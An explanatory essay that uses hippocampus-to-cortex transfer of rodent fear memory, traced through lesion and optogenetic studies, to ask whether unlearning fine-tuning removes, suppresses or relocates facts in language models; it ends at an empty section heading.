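# Transfer of fear memory from hippocampus to cortex as a model for what fine-tuning does to knowledge stored in language models

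## The question and the background it needs

In contextual fear conditioning, a rat or mouse gets a foot shock in a distinctive chamber and later freezes when returned to it. At first the memory seems to need the hippocampus, a curved structure beneath the cortex. As Marks, Yokose and colleagues (2022) summarize in *Neuronal Ensembles Organize Activity to Generate Contextual Memory*, destroying the hippocampus soon after the shock usually abolishes the fear, while destroying it some weeks later usually leaves the fear intact.

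Machine unlearning is a set of techniques for removing chosen facts from a trained language model while keeping its other abilities. Suppose a model outputs "Ghent" when a user asks where Teodora Lindqvist, an invented architect, was born. The developers then fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples picked for the purpose, and it now outputs "I don't know".

Where is the memory now in each case? The rat's fear behaviour persists without the tissue it once seemed to depend on, so the rest of the brain must be enough to support it. The model's behaviour has disappeared after fine-tuning, but nobody has yet shown that any part of the network lost anything.

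Neuroscientists have a well-known explanation for the rat called systems consolidation, in which the memory comes to depend less on the hippocampus and more on the cortex over some weeks. The comparison suggests that fine-tuning might likewise move "Ghent" from one part of the network to another. The animal evidence does not clearly support this, because neuroscientists disagree about what it means and nobody is trying to erase the rat's memory during those weeks.

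### Fear of a place

The chamber has its own look, smell and floor texture. The experimenter puts the animal in, lets it explore, delivers one or more shocks through the floor and takes it out again. The animal needs time to explore because it must learn what the place is like before it can connect the place with the shock. Marks and colleagues explain that an animal shocked within about 24 seconds of entering a new chamber does not come to fear the chamber unless it has explored it beforehand.

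A day or several weeks later, the experimenter returns the animal to the chamber without shocking it and records how long it freezes. Freezing, in which the animal stops all movement except breathing, is a rodent's natural response to danger. It is convenient to measure because the animal needs no training to produce it and an observer or a camera can time it. Experimenters compare the result with freezing in an unfamiliar chamber to check that the animal fears the original chamber and not chambers in general.

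An animal that freezes in the chamber where it was shocked, but not in a different one, remembers something. A failure to freeze is harder to interpret, because the animal may have forgotten or may remember without showing it. Brain damage could also have left it unable to stay still. To check for this, many experiments also pair the shock with a tone, since a rat that freezes at the tone is evidently still able to freeze.

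The tone is also useful because fear of a tone needs much less of the brain than fear of a place. Yavas, Gonzalez and Fanselow (2019), in *Interactions between the hippocampus, prefrontal cortex, and amygdala support complex learning*, describe a short path that is enough for learning to fear a tone. It starts in the part of the thalamus that relays sound and leads to the amygdala, a cluster of cells that links a stimulus with danger. From there it continues to a midbrain region called the periaqueductal gray. A place is harder to learn about because it has many features, none as striking as a sudden sound, and they are present the whole time instead of arriving just before the shock.

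When an animal learns to fear a chamber, according to Yavas and colleagues, the hippocampus supplies the details that let the animal recognise it, and the amygdala supplies the knowledge that it is bad. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, seems to combine the two. The relevant part lies along the inner wall of each hemisphere and has three areas in rodents, from top to bottom: the anterior cingulate, the prelimbic and the infralimbic cortex. Yavas and colleagues assign the combining role to the prelimbic area, while experiments on weeks-old fear have often targeted the anterior cingulate. On the usual account, the amygdala stays involved throughout, and the balance between hippocampus and prefrontal cortex shifts over the weeks.

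Yavas and colleagues also warn against matching each kind of memory to a single structure, since even a modestly complex memory arises from interactions among several regions. "Where is the memory?" is therefore shorthand for asking which regions the memory depends on at a given time. Experiments can identify those regions, which is somewhat different from finding the place that contains the memory.

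### Facts in the weights of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while people use the model. Published unlearning experiments often use small models, with seven or eight billion weights.

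For each token the model computes a vector, the hidden state, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"; many papers say "feed-forward layer"), and both add something to the vector:

$$X^{\ell+1} = X^{\ell} + A^{\ell} + M^{\ell}$$

Here $X^{\ell}$ is the hidden state that enters layer $\ell$, $A^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention block and $M^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP block. Attention carries information between positions in the text, so the model can use the name "Lindqvist" when it processes "born in" a few tokens later. The MLP block works on each position separately. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the standard account, in which the MLP blocks mostly store facts and attention mostly extracts and moves them.

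How could an MLP block store a fact? Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed an answer that most later work builds on. The block has two weight matrices. The rows of the first act as *keys*, each of which responds to some pattern in the text so far. The block compares the incoming vector $x$ with every key and gets one number per key, a *coefficient*, which is large when the pattern is there. The second matrix holds one *value vector* for each key, and a value vector makes certain next tokens more likely. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient:

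$$M = f(xW_K)\,W_V = mW_V = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

where $W_K$ contains the keys, $W_V$ contains the value vectors, $f$ is a simple non-linear function and $m$ is the list of coefficients. To illustrate, Geva and colleagues describe a key that responds to text about a period of time ending in "a", with a value vector that favours "while" as the next word. The model they studied had 4,096 such pairs in each of its 16 layers.

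In Lindqvist's case, a key in layer 12 might respond to her name together with "born in", giving a coefficient of 0.9, and its value vector $v$ might favour "Ghent". The pair would then contribute $0.9v$ to the output. Fine-tuning can bring that contribution to zero by wiping out $v$, or by altering the key or anything that feeds into it until the coefficient falls to 0. In the second case, the vector that favours "Ghent" is still in the weights, unchanged.

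Treating each fact as stored in a single key-value pair is a simplification. Geva and colleagues report that a typical input activates hundreds of pairs in a layer, and that the sum of their outputs usually favours a token that none of the pairs favours alone. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same sum and presents the idea that the pairs are memories as one interpretation of it. A real fact is probably spread over many pairs and several layers, so "layer 12" below stands for whichever pairs and layers the answer depends on.

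### Training a fact away

Training reduces a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a single token, the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "Ghent" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at a probability of 0.01, it is about 4.6. Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a finished model, using a smaller set of texts.

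To make a model lose facts, developers prepare two sets of texts. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set stands for everything it should keep. The simplest objective that uses both is *gradient difference*, which Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write as

$$\text{Loss} = -\,\text{Loss}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \text{Loss}_{\text{retain}}$$

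Because of the minus sign, lowering the total means *raising* the loss on the forget-set sentence "Lindqvist was born in Ghent", while the second term keeps the loss on everything else low. The number $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. With $\alpha = 0$ the method becomes plain gradient ascent, which often wrecks the model's output in general (Li, Geng and colleagues, *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, 2025). The first term also has no lower bound, because $-\log p$ grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so developers have to choose when to stop training. Newer methods design the two terms differently, but most still pair a forget loss with a retain loss, according to *On the Plasticity Collapse in Continual Machine Unlearning* (2026).

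Both terms of gradient difference depend on the weights only through the model's output probabilities. Suppose one version of the model has the value vector for "Ghent" erased and another has that vector's coefficient at zero. If the two versions give the same probabilities on both sets, they get exactly the same loss, so the training procedure does not inherently favor the version that the developers wanted.

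### Four things that could have happened to "Ghent"

The first is *removal*, which means the information can no longer be recovered from any part of the weights. Someone with a complete copy of the model and any tool they liked could do no better at naming Lindqvist's birthplace than someone who had never had the model (Deeb and Roger formalize this condition). But if the weights still connect Lindqvist with a school in Ghent, the birthplace is not hard to infer, so removal is clearly defined only for facts that can't be inferred from anything else in the model.

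In *suppression*, the information stays where it was, but the model no longer expresses it. Here the value vector is intact and its coefficient is zero.

*Relocation* means that the information comes to depend on a part of the network that did not hold it before fine-tuning. For example, layer 12 loses "Ghent" and layer 20 acquires it. This could happen even when fine-tuning is meant to destroy the fact. If the retain set includes an article that mentions "the Ghent-born architect" in passing, the forget loss pushes the model to lose its old route to "Ghent" while the retain loss favors having some route, so a new one could form elsewhere. The new route might produce "Ghent" in the context of that article but not when a user asks for the fact directly. Experiments are needed to find out whether anything like this happens in real models.

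In *prior duplication*, layers 12 and 20 both held the fact before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning erased the copy in layer 12, and the copy already in layer 20 survived. This is plausible because a fact usually appears in many documents and wordings during the original training, and nothing forces the model to store them all in one place.

| | Layer 12, before | Layer 12, after | Layer 20, before | Layer 20, after | Answer after fine-tuning |
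|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Ghent | nothing | nothing | nothing | "I don't know" |
| Suppression | Ghent | Ghent, unused | nothing | nothing | "I don't know" |
| Relocation | Ghent | nothing | nothing | Ghent, unused | "I don't know" |
| Prior duplication | Ghent | nothing | Ghent | Ghent, unused | "I don't know" |

Someone who can only question the model sees just the last column, which is the same in every row. More questions might help, since an unused copy may respond to a different wording, but repeated failures would prove little because there is always another wording to try. Examining the layers of the fine-tuned model helps more, but relocation and prior duplication still look the same, because in both cases layer 12 is empty and layer 20 contains "Ghent". Telling them apart requires examining layer 20 before fine-tuning.

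The same difficulty arises with rats. A rat that still freezes in fear after losing its hippocampus would look the same whether the memory had moved to the cortex over the preceding weeks or the cortex had held its own record from the first day.

### Who needs the fact to be gone

For some purposes a silent model is good enough. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, treat removal and suppression as separate goals, and suspect that in many cases suppression is what people really care about. They cite a 2019 ruling of the EU's Court of Justice on the "right to be forgotten", under which Google had to keep certain results out of searches for a person's name but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. (By "removal" they mean retraining a model without the data in question, which is a narrower idea than the one above. They stress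 that even a model retrained in this way can still produce the missing information, by generalising from similar data or because a user supplies part of it.)

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, with exceptions, that an organisation erase their personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the authorities that enforce the regulation, addressed language models in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even when the model wasn't designed to reveal them. A model counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the regulation, only if there is an insignificant chance of getting personal data out of it, whether by querying it or by extracting them from the model directly. At best, suppression stops queries from revealing the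 data, but it doesn't prevent direct extraction.

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, says in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data in this sense, so the right to erasure applies to them. It also lets developers weigh the cost of retraining, and they can sometimes lawfully refuse a request. That makes cheaper unlearning methods attractive, but *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) objects that the approximate ones suppress the influence of the data without removing it. The paper adds that someone who can only query a model may wrongly conclude that it does not store their data.

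Developers usually train models to refuse requests for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, but people keep finding prompts that get around the refusals. Deeb and Roger argue that a model whose weights do not contain the knowledge would be safer than one that merely refuses, and that filtering the original training data and retraining from scratch is impractical at the scale involved. The difference between removal and refusal matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can access the model's internals or fine-tune it again without the developer's filters. Even removal has limits, since, as Bogen and colleagues note, formulas for toxic molecules follow from high-school chemistry, which nobody wants a model to lose.

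Relocation would also make it harder to certify that a fact had been deleted. If a developer traced "Ghent" to layer 12 and fine-tuning then moved it to layer 20, finding layer 12 empty would look like direct evidence that the fact was gone, even though the model still stored it.

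## Rats with hippocampal damage at different delays after conditioning

People with damage to the hippocampus often lose memories from the years just before the damage and keep older ones. Wiltgen (2013), in *New methods for understanding systems consolidation*, describes a patient, E.P., who could remember the city where he grew up 50 years earlier but could not learn the neighbourhood where he had lived for the past six years. Cases like this suggested that old memories stop needing the hippocampus, but they don't show whether age itself protects a memory. E.P. must have walked his childhood streets thousands of times, and that repetition might have mattered more than the memory's age. Experimenters can separate the two in rats by giving every animal a single training session and then choosing the day of the damage.

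### Fear that survives a late lesion

Kim and Fanselow (1992), in *Modality-specific retrograde amnesia of fear*, trained rats to fear both a chamber and a tone. According to Sutherland (2026), in *Life, the Hippocampus, and Everything*, the rats received 15 pairings of the tone with a foot shock in one session, and strong odorants under the floor bars were among the features of the chamber they could learn. Kim and Fanselow then used an electric current to damage the hippocampus in separate groups of rats 1, 7, 14 or 28 days after training. The damage was small, covering about a quarter of the dorsal (upper) hippocampus according to Sparks, Lehmann and colleagues (2011), in *Suppression of Neurotoxic Lesion-Induced Seizure Activity*.

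Rats with hippocampal lesions made one day after training showed no fear of the chamber, while rats with later lesions still froze there. The results at the middle delays are less clear. According to Sparks and colleagues, 28 days was the first delay at which lesioned rats did significantly better than the one-day group. The same rats showed normal fear of the tone at every delay.

The tone serves as the control. Since the rats with one-day lesions still froze at it, they could still freeze and had not lost all memory of the shocks, so the lesion took away something specific to the place. (The control isn't perfect, because a mild general impairment might show up only on the harder task of remembering a chamber.)

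Another problem is that the groups differ in more than the age of the memory. Rats that have surgery four weeks after conditioning are older and bigger than rats that have it after a day, and the same operation may do less damage in them. *Hippocampal area CA1 and remote memory in rats* (Ocampo, Squire and Clark, 2017) reports lesions that were meant to be identical but destroyed 88.7% of the target in the early group and only 71.7% in the late one.

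Anagnostaras, Maren and Fanselow (1999) trained each rat to fear one chamber 50 days before surgery and another one day before it, so that a single lesion affected an old memory and a new one in the same brain. The rats lost the recent fear and kept the old one. Restlessness alone can't explain this, because it would have reduced freezing in both chambers. *Hippocampus and contextual fear conditioning* (Anagnostaras, Gale and Fanselow, 2001) describes the loss of recent but not old fear as the general result of dorsal lesions, which also leave memory of the tone intact.

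In 2004 Paul Frankland and colleagues temporarily inactivated the anterior cingulate cortex in mice. The mice failed to recall fear that was several weeks old but still recalled recent fear, the reverse of the hippocampal result. Old memories are therefore not simply more resistant to damage than new ones, since they would then survive damage to any part of the brain better. Wiltgen cites this experiment among several in which old memories, of fear and of other things, needed the medial prefrontal cortex.

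Measurements of brain activity partly support the lesion results. *c-fos* is a gene that neurons switch on when they have been strongly active. *Hippocampal neurogenesis enhancers promote forgetting of remote fear memory after hippocampal reactivation* summarizes earlier work in which recalling recent fear switched on *c-fos* in the hippocampus but not the anterior cingulate, while recalling remote fear switched it on in the anterior cingulate but not the hippocampus. But those animals spent only three minutes in the chamber during the test. When the paper's own experiments gave some animals a longer reminder, remote fear activated the hippocampus too, so its inactivity in the earlier work was partly due to the short test.

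### What the two delays can establish

A hippocampal lesion made one day after conditioning is permanent, and the rat has to recover from surgery before the test, so it lacks the tissue both during the test and in the days before it. The lesion therefore can't distinguish between three possible explanations for the rat's failure to freeze: the lost tissue contained the memory, the rat needed the tissue to recall a memory stored elsewhere, or another region had a weak record of the chamber and needed the hippocampus for a while longer to strengthen it.

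Rats whose hippocampus is lesioned 28 days after conditioning still fear the chamber, so the rest of the brain can produce the fear by then, but an uninjured rat may still use its hippocampus to recall the chamber. Wiltgen's laboratory used mice in which neurons active during learning made a long-lasting fluorescent protein, so the researchers could identify those cells later. Two weeks after training, when the mice could recall the chamber without the hippocampus, hippocampal cells that had been active during learning still became active again during recall. Wiltgen takes this as support for a modified theory in which the cortex acquires a usable memory without replacing the one in the hippocampus.

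Together, the two lesions show that the memory's dependence on the damaged tissue changed between day 1 and day 28. They do not show that its content moved to the cortex, because Kim and Fanselow would have seen the same result if the cortex already held a copy. The "Ghent" example has the same ambiguity. Experiments that label prefrontal cells during training address this question directly.

Frankland's result shows that the anterior cingulate becomes necessary for recalling the memory, but it doesn't show that the memory was copied there either. The anterior cingulate might, for example, help the animal search for a memory stored in other regions.

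### Old fear that does not survive

Robert Sutherland's laboratory, now at the University of Lethbridge, has compared recent and old memories in rats since the 1980s and has never found a reliable difference in how well the memories survive hippocampal damage. Researchers call this result a *flat gradient* and the pattern that Kim and Fanselow found a *temporal gradient*.

Sparks and colleagues, from the same laboratory, let 52 rats explore a chamber for three minutes and then gave each one five shocks, about a minute apart. One week or five weeks later (the paper's abstract gives 24 hours for the shorter delay), they injected some of the rats with a toxin that destroyed about 85% of the hippocampus, damaging both the dorsal and ventral (lower) parts. Eleven days after surgery, they put each rat back in the chamber for five minutes. Rats that had surgery without brain damage froze a great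 deal at both delays. The lesioned rats froze much less, and the reduction was as large at five weeks as at one.

Ocampo and colleagues found the same result with a more selective lesion. They destroyed about 80% of CA1, the part of the hippocampus that sends its output to the cortex, while sparing most of the rest of the hippocampus. Each group had 16 rats. The lesion cut freezing in the chamber from 50.5% of the time to 4.8% in rats that had surgery one to three days after training, and from 65.2% to 12.5% in rats that had surgery after about a month. Partisanship is an unlikely explanation for this result, because Larry Squire, one of the three authors, is also one of the main architects of the theory it counts against.

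The table shows these experiments alongside the others that Sparks and colleagues list. Experiments by Maren and colleagues in 1997 and Winocur and colleagues in 2009 found a temporal gradient, but those by Lehmann and colleagues in 2007 and Sutherland and colleagues in 2008 did not.

| Experiment | Damage to the hippocampus | Method | Did old fear survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Fanselow | 25%, dorsal | Electric current | Yes, at 28 days |
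| Anagnostaras, Maren and Fanselow, 1999 | 25%, dorsal | Electric current | Yes, at 50 days |
| Maren and colleagues, 1997 | 40%, dorsal | Toxin | Yes at 100 days, but not at 28 |
| Winocur and colleagues, 2009 | 70%, dorsal and ventral | Toxin | Yes, at 28 days |
| Lehmann and colleagues, 2007 | 40%, dorsal; or 85%, both parts | Toxin | No, up to 180 days |
| Sutherland and colleagues, 2008 | 40%, dorsal; 40%, ventral; or 85%, both parts | Toxin | No, up to 84 days |
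| Sparks and colleagues | 85%, both parts | Toxin | No, at 35 days |
| Ocampo and colleagues | 80% of CA1, both parts | Toxin | No, at 31 to 33 days |

Ocampo and colleagues add to the second camp an experiment by Broadbent and Clark (2013), in which even a lesion confined to the dorsal hippocampus impaired both recent and remote fear memory. Sutherland also mentions hearing, at meetings and on visits, of several data sets with equal loss at both delays that nobody published because they showed "no effect" of delay. This account is second-hand and comes from one side of the argument, but such a bias is plausible and would make temporal gradients more common in published experiments than in all the experiments that were run.

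### Why the laboratories might disagree

Sparks and colleagues argue that the small lesions in the first two experiments left enough hippocampus to support the old memory. This explanation is incomplete on its own, because the same spared tissue failed to support the one-day-old memory. Sutherland suggests that new memories need time to stabilize within individual cells and their connections, and that damage a day after training could disrupt this process in the surviving tissue next to the lesion. By 28 days, that tissue would have stabilized and could support the memory. This would look like a transfer to the cortex even though none had occurred. Sutherland also doubts that the vulnerable period has the same cause in rats and human patients, because it lasts only a day or two in some rat experiments but years in patients.

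The proposal fits Kim and Fanselow's data but not everything in the table. Maren and colleagues found that hippocampal damage still impaired fear memory 28 days after conditioning but not at 100 days, which seems far too slow for a process inside single cells. (Sparks and colleagues distrust that experiment because it scored each rat by the one 64-second stretch of the test, out of eight, with the most freezing, while most researchers average over the whole session.) Lesion size alone does not explain why some studies found a gradient and others did not. Winocur and colleagues found one after destroying 70% of the hippocampus, and dorsal lesions of about 40% appear in both groups of studies.

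Defenders of the temporal gradient worry that large lesions might weaken fear in general, because the ventral part of CA1 sends fibres to the amygdala, which rats need for fear memories of any age. Anagnostaras and colleagues point out that complete hippocampal damage can abolish fear of the tone as well as fear of the chamber, at every delay. They interpret this as a failure of the control in experiments that use the tone as one. Sutherland's group accepts the observation but concludes that the hippocampus contributes permanently to memory for tones too.

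Some evidence favours Sutherland's side. Ocampo and colleagues suggest that a malfunctioning amygdala might explain their result, but they note that rats with large hippocampal lesions sometimes learn a new fear of a chamber normally, which would be strange if their amygdala were impaired. Their rats also failed at both delays in a water maze, a task that requires swimming to a hidden platform and does not involve freezing. However, their experiment lacks a tone control like Kim and Fanselow's. They tested fear of a tone, but in training they left a gap between the tone and the shock. That version of the task depends on the hippocampus, and the lesioned rats failed it too.

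**Lesion method.** An electric current destroys everything around the electrode, including fibres that only pass through. A toxin such as NMDA mainly kills local cells, by overexciting them, but it also sets off seizures that last for hours and can spread. If the cortex had only a fragile record of the chamber, seizures might destroy it and produce a flat gradient that the hippocampal lesion alone would not. To test this, Sparks and colleagues gave some rats NMDA alone and others NMDA with tetrodotoxin, which blocks nerve impulses. Tetrodotoxin reduced seizures to a level indistinguishable from zero without shrinking the lesion. The rats given tetrodotoxin froze slightly more than those given NMDA alone, so the seizures had done some harm. But the rats given tetrodotoxin were still severely impaired, and equally so at both delays.

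Fifteen shocks might create a stronger memory than five, which might then reach the cortex sooner. Sutherland could not repeat Kim and Fanselow's procedure exactly because his university's Animal Care Committee never permitted 15 shocks in a session. With 12, the most it allowed, rats still lost their fear when the hippocampus was damaged, even four months after training. His group also tried pairing the shocks with a tone, as Winocur and colleagues had, and again found that the memory loss did not depend on the delay. The odorants in Kim and Fanselow's chamber might still explain the different results, since hippocampal damage affects old memories of smells and of sights differently.

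Spacing did make a difference. Lehmann and colleagues found in 2009 that rats trained in repeated sessions spread over time kept their fear after hippocampal damage, whether the memory was recent or old. Rats that had the same number of learning episodes in rapid succession lost it. Lehmann and McNamara later got a similar effect by training rats once and then reminding them repeatedly. Sutherland proposes that some temporal gradients are effects of repetition, because a longer wait before surgery leaves more time for something to remind the rat of the chamber. This seems to be the most interesting of the explanations, because it allows a memory to become independent of the hippocampus, but not through the passage of time alone. It would also fit E.P.'s memory of his childhood streets.

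A flat gradient could be a floor effect, because when two groups both freeze for close to 0% of the test, the test may miss a real difference between them. In Ocampo and colleagues' data, rats with early lesions froze about a tenth as much as normal, and rats with late lesions about a fifth as much. That difference could be a faint temporal gradient, noise, or a result of the smaller lesions in the late group. But a floor effect can't make a surviving memory look like a missing one. If month-old fear had survived as it did in Kim and Fanselow's study, the lesioned rats would have frozen for something like 65% of the time, but they froze for 12.5%.

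None of these explanations accounts for all the results in the table. The safest conclusion is that a temporal gradient occurs under some conditions that nobody has fully identified, and that a single training session followed by a large lesion usually doesn't produce one.

### Three theories and what each predicts

*Standard consolidation theory* holds that the hippocampus is needed only for a limited time, but accounts of the theory differ on whether content moves to the cortex. *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* (Park and Kaang, 2026) describes memories as stored first in the hippocampus and then transferred to the cortex. In Wiltgen's version, the cortical regions take part in the original learning. The hippocampus reactivates them during recall and rest, and each reactivation strengthens the connections between them until they can retrieve the memory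 unaided. The cortex in this version gains links between pieces it already had, rather than new content.

Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed *multiple trace theory* because patients with hippocampal damage often recall even old events inaccurately. The theory holds that detailed memories permanently involve the hippocampus, while the cortex can support a general version. It also holds that recalling an old memory recruits a new set of hippocampal cells, so an old memory should have more traces than a recent one and be more likely to survive partial damage. Sutherland interprets the theory as allowing a temporal gradient for detailed memories of events after partial damage and for general knowledge after complete damage. He reports that his group has looked for both patterns and found neither.

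Gordon Winocur and Moscovitch developed this into a *transformation* theory, in which the memory changes over time. The hippocampus keeps the detailed version, the cortex builds up a less detailed one, and the two versions keep interacting. A rat lesioned long after conditioning would still freeze in the chamber, but it would recall something like "small metal boxes are dangerous" and should freeze in a similar box too. Wiltgen, citing 2010 work by his own group among others, concludes that whether an old memory needs the hippocampus depends on the quality of the memory retrieved.

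The last row of the table below gives Sutherland's view that if a memory from a single episode depends on the hippocampus at first, it always will.

| Theory | Lesion after one day | Lesion after several weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard consolidation | Fear lost | Fear survives |
| Multiple trace | Fear lost | After complete damage, detailed memory lost; after partial damage, it may survive |
| Transformation | Fear lost | Fear survives but is imprecise, so the rat also freezes in a similar chamber |
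| Permanent dependence | Fear lost | Fear lost |

Every theory predicts the same result for the early lesion, so only the late one can distinguish them. To separate standard consolidation from transformation, researchers must also measure freezing in a second chamber similar to the original. Park and Kaang cite an experiment in which rats with hippocampal lesions froze more than usual in such a chamber, even after a reminder of the original one, as transformation theory predicts. *Hippocampal function is not required for the precision of remote place memory* reports evidence against the theory. In one test without shocks, the researchers measured how much animals moved in a familiar chamber, in a different chamber, and in the familiar chamber in a different room. The animals' memory for the place did not become less precise over time.

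Transformation theory also has trouble explaining the flat gradients. If rats form a rough cortical memory of a dangerous chamber over a month, Ocampo and colleagues' late group should still have had one after the lesion, and should have frozen in the chamber where they got the shocks. A defender of the theory would have to say that those rats had not yet formed a usable general memory, or that the lesion stopped them from acting on it.

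Park and Kaang's review cites experiments in which lesions more than a week after conditioning left fear intact, and others in which lesions impaired recent and remote fear alike. It does not settle the conflict. Park and Kaang hold that memories become less dependent on the hippocampus over time and that the hippocampus passes information to the cortex, but they think the hippocampus and cortex remain interdependent when an animal recalls an old fear. They also discuss *indexing theory*, according to which the cortex holds the content of an old memory while a small group of hippocampal cells keeps an index that retrieves it. If that is right, a late lesion could abolish the fear even though the cortex still held everything the rat had learned about the chamber.

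Much of Park and Kaang's newer evidence comes from switching cells off temporarily. Ocampo and colleagues also trust such methods more than lesions like their own, and they think the principle of systems consolidation is well supported despite their result. Temporary silencing avoids a weakness of all the lesion experiments. Rats need a week or more to recover from surgery, and the rest of the brain may adapt to the damage before anyone tests their memory.

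## Silencing the hippocampus briefly or for longer

To find out what an uninjured animal relies on, experimenters need to switch off the hippocampus during the test. Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories*, did this in mice with optogenetics, a technique for controlling neurons with light. They used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to the excitatory neurons of dorsal CA1, and 94% of those neurons produced the protein. Green light from an optical fibre suppressed most of their firing. In anaesthetised mice, firing fell from 2.4 to 0.5 spikes per second and recovered once the light went off.

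Each mouse received two shocks in a chamber, each following a tone. Different groups then had five-minute memory tests at delays from one day to 12 weeks. Control mice went through the same procedure, but their neurons either lacked the protein or never received the light.

Four weeks after training, the mice with CA1 silenced froze for 14% of the test and the controls for 70%. The next day, without the light, the groups froze for 45% and 52%, so the silencing had blocked recall without damaging the memory. Fear of the tone did not differ significantly between the groups at four weeks. Silencing CA1 still blocked fear of the chamber at nine and 12 weeks, and Park and Kaang cite an experiment in which it impaired memories more than six months old.

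In another group, tested five weeks after training, the experimenters turned on the light only after the mice had recognised the chamber and started freezing. The mice stopped freezing at once, and froze for 16% of the rest of the session, compared with 65% in controls. CA1 therefore seems to be needed both to trigger the memory and to sustain the fear.

### Half an hour to adjust

Other laboratories had silenced the hippocampus with drugs and found that old fear survived. Goshen and colleagues repeated this with two drugs, one that stops nerve impulses and one that blocks excitatory signals between neurons. The drugs cut day-old fear from 57% to 26%. Month-old fear was 94% without the drugs and 84% with them, which was not a significant difference. The same laboratory had found the opposite for month-old fear with its other method of silencing.

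Drugs act over minutes rather than within milliseconds, as light does. To check whether this difference in speed mattered, the experimenters turned the light on 30 minutes before the test and left it on until the end. This time the mice still showed the month-old fear. When the experimenters tested the same mice a day later with the light on only during the test, the fear was largely gone again.

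| Age of the memory | When the light was on | Freezing, controls | Freezing, CA1 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 days | Test only | 43% | 6% |
| 1 day | From 30 minutes before the test | 32% | 4% |
| 4 weeks, first experiment | Test only | 70% | 14% |
| 4 weeks, second experiment | Test only | 73% | 27% |
| 4 weeks, second experiment | From 30 minutes before the test | 70% | 68% |
| The same mice as in the row above, a day later | Test only | 56% | 28% |
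| 9 weeks | Test only | 32% | 11% |
| 12 weeks | Test only | 30% | 9% |

The crucial comparison, with the light on from 30 minutes before the test, had only four silenced mice and three controls. The effect reversed in the same animals a day later, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but seven mice are still few to support so much theory.

Goshen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the light had stopped working after half an hour. In slices of brain tissue, the light suppressed firing for the full 30 minutes. In living mice, levels of c-Fos, the protein made from the *c-fos* gene, were as low in CA1 after long silencing as after brief silencing. Long silencing also still abolished fear learned a day earlier.

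A harder objection is that the light may interfere with perception instead of memory. A mouse whose CA1 is suddenly silenced might not recognise where it is, but might reorient itself within half an hour. Goshen and colleagues reply that such a recovery should have helped with day-old fear too, which it didn't. They concede that this doesn't fully rule out the objection, because a mouse's perception of a familiar chamber could change over the weeks.

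The experimenters also measured c-Fos elsewhere in the brain. In control mice, recalling month-old fear increased activity in the anterior cingulate and the amygdala. Silencing CA1 only during the test reduced activity in both. After the longer silencing, the amygdala was as active as in controls, which fits the mice's normal freezing. The anterior cingulate was more active than in controls, which Goshen and colleagues interpret as compensation for the missing hippocampus. That is plausible, but c-Fos shows only that cells were active, not that their activity produced the freezing.

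They then silenced the anterior cingulate. Day-old fear was unaffected, but month-old fear fell from 82% to 54% when the light was on only during the test, and from 78% to 45% when it was also on for the half hour before. So extra time helped the mice cope with the loss of CA1 but not with the loss of the anterior cingulate. The mice still froze for about half of the test, so either other regions supported part of the old fear or the light missed part of the anterior cingulate.

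### What a surviving memory implies

The mice received no shocks during the 30 minutes before the test, so the rest of the brain can't have learned in that time that the chamber was dangerous. It must already have had enough information to produce the fear. It apparently lacked that information a day after training, because giving it half an hour to adjust made no difference then. Something outside dorsal CA1 therefore changed over the four weeks, as standard consolidation theory predicts.

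The experiment also counts against the claim that by four weeks the hippocampus has finished its part and recall has moved elsewhere. An uninjured mouse still seems to use CA1 to recall the chamber at 12 weeks. When CA1 is silenced, the mouse can't produce the fear at first, but within half an hour it can. A lesion experiment would miss the initial failure. Kim and Fanselow's rats, which kept their fear after a lesion at 28 days, might have been unable to recall the chamber just after the damage and then switched to a route their brains had not been using, so their preserved fear may reflect compensation rather than a finished transfer.

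Slow silencing methods can't separate these possibilities. *Tracking the Time-Dependent Role of the Hippocampus in Memory Recall Using DREADDs* (2016) used an artificial receptor that quiets hippocampal neurons when the animal receives a particular drug. The drug blocked recall one to two days after training but not at seven weeks. At four weeks it disrupted recall in only some of the mice, and the average effect was not significant until the researchers excluded the two animals with the least receptor. These results could equally reflect the memory gradually leaving the hippocampus or the brain getting better with time at compensating while the drug takes hold.

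Most of the hippocampus also lies outside dorsal CA1. Goshen and colleagues found normal activity in ventral CA1, the dentate gyrus and CA3 while the light was on, so some of the compensation might have come from these areas. That would help explain why Ocampo and colleagues' rats lost month-old fear despite having time to recover, since their lesions destroyed both dorsal and ventral CA1. But Broadbent and Clark found that lesions confined to the dorsal hippocampus also impaired old fear, so the time available for adjustment does not explain all the differences between the results.

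### Learning the chamber without a hippocampus

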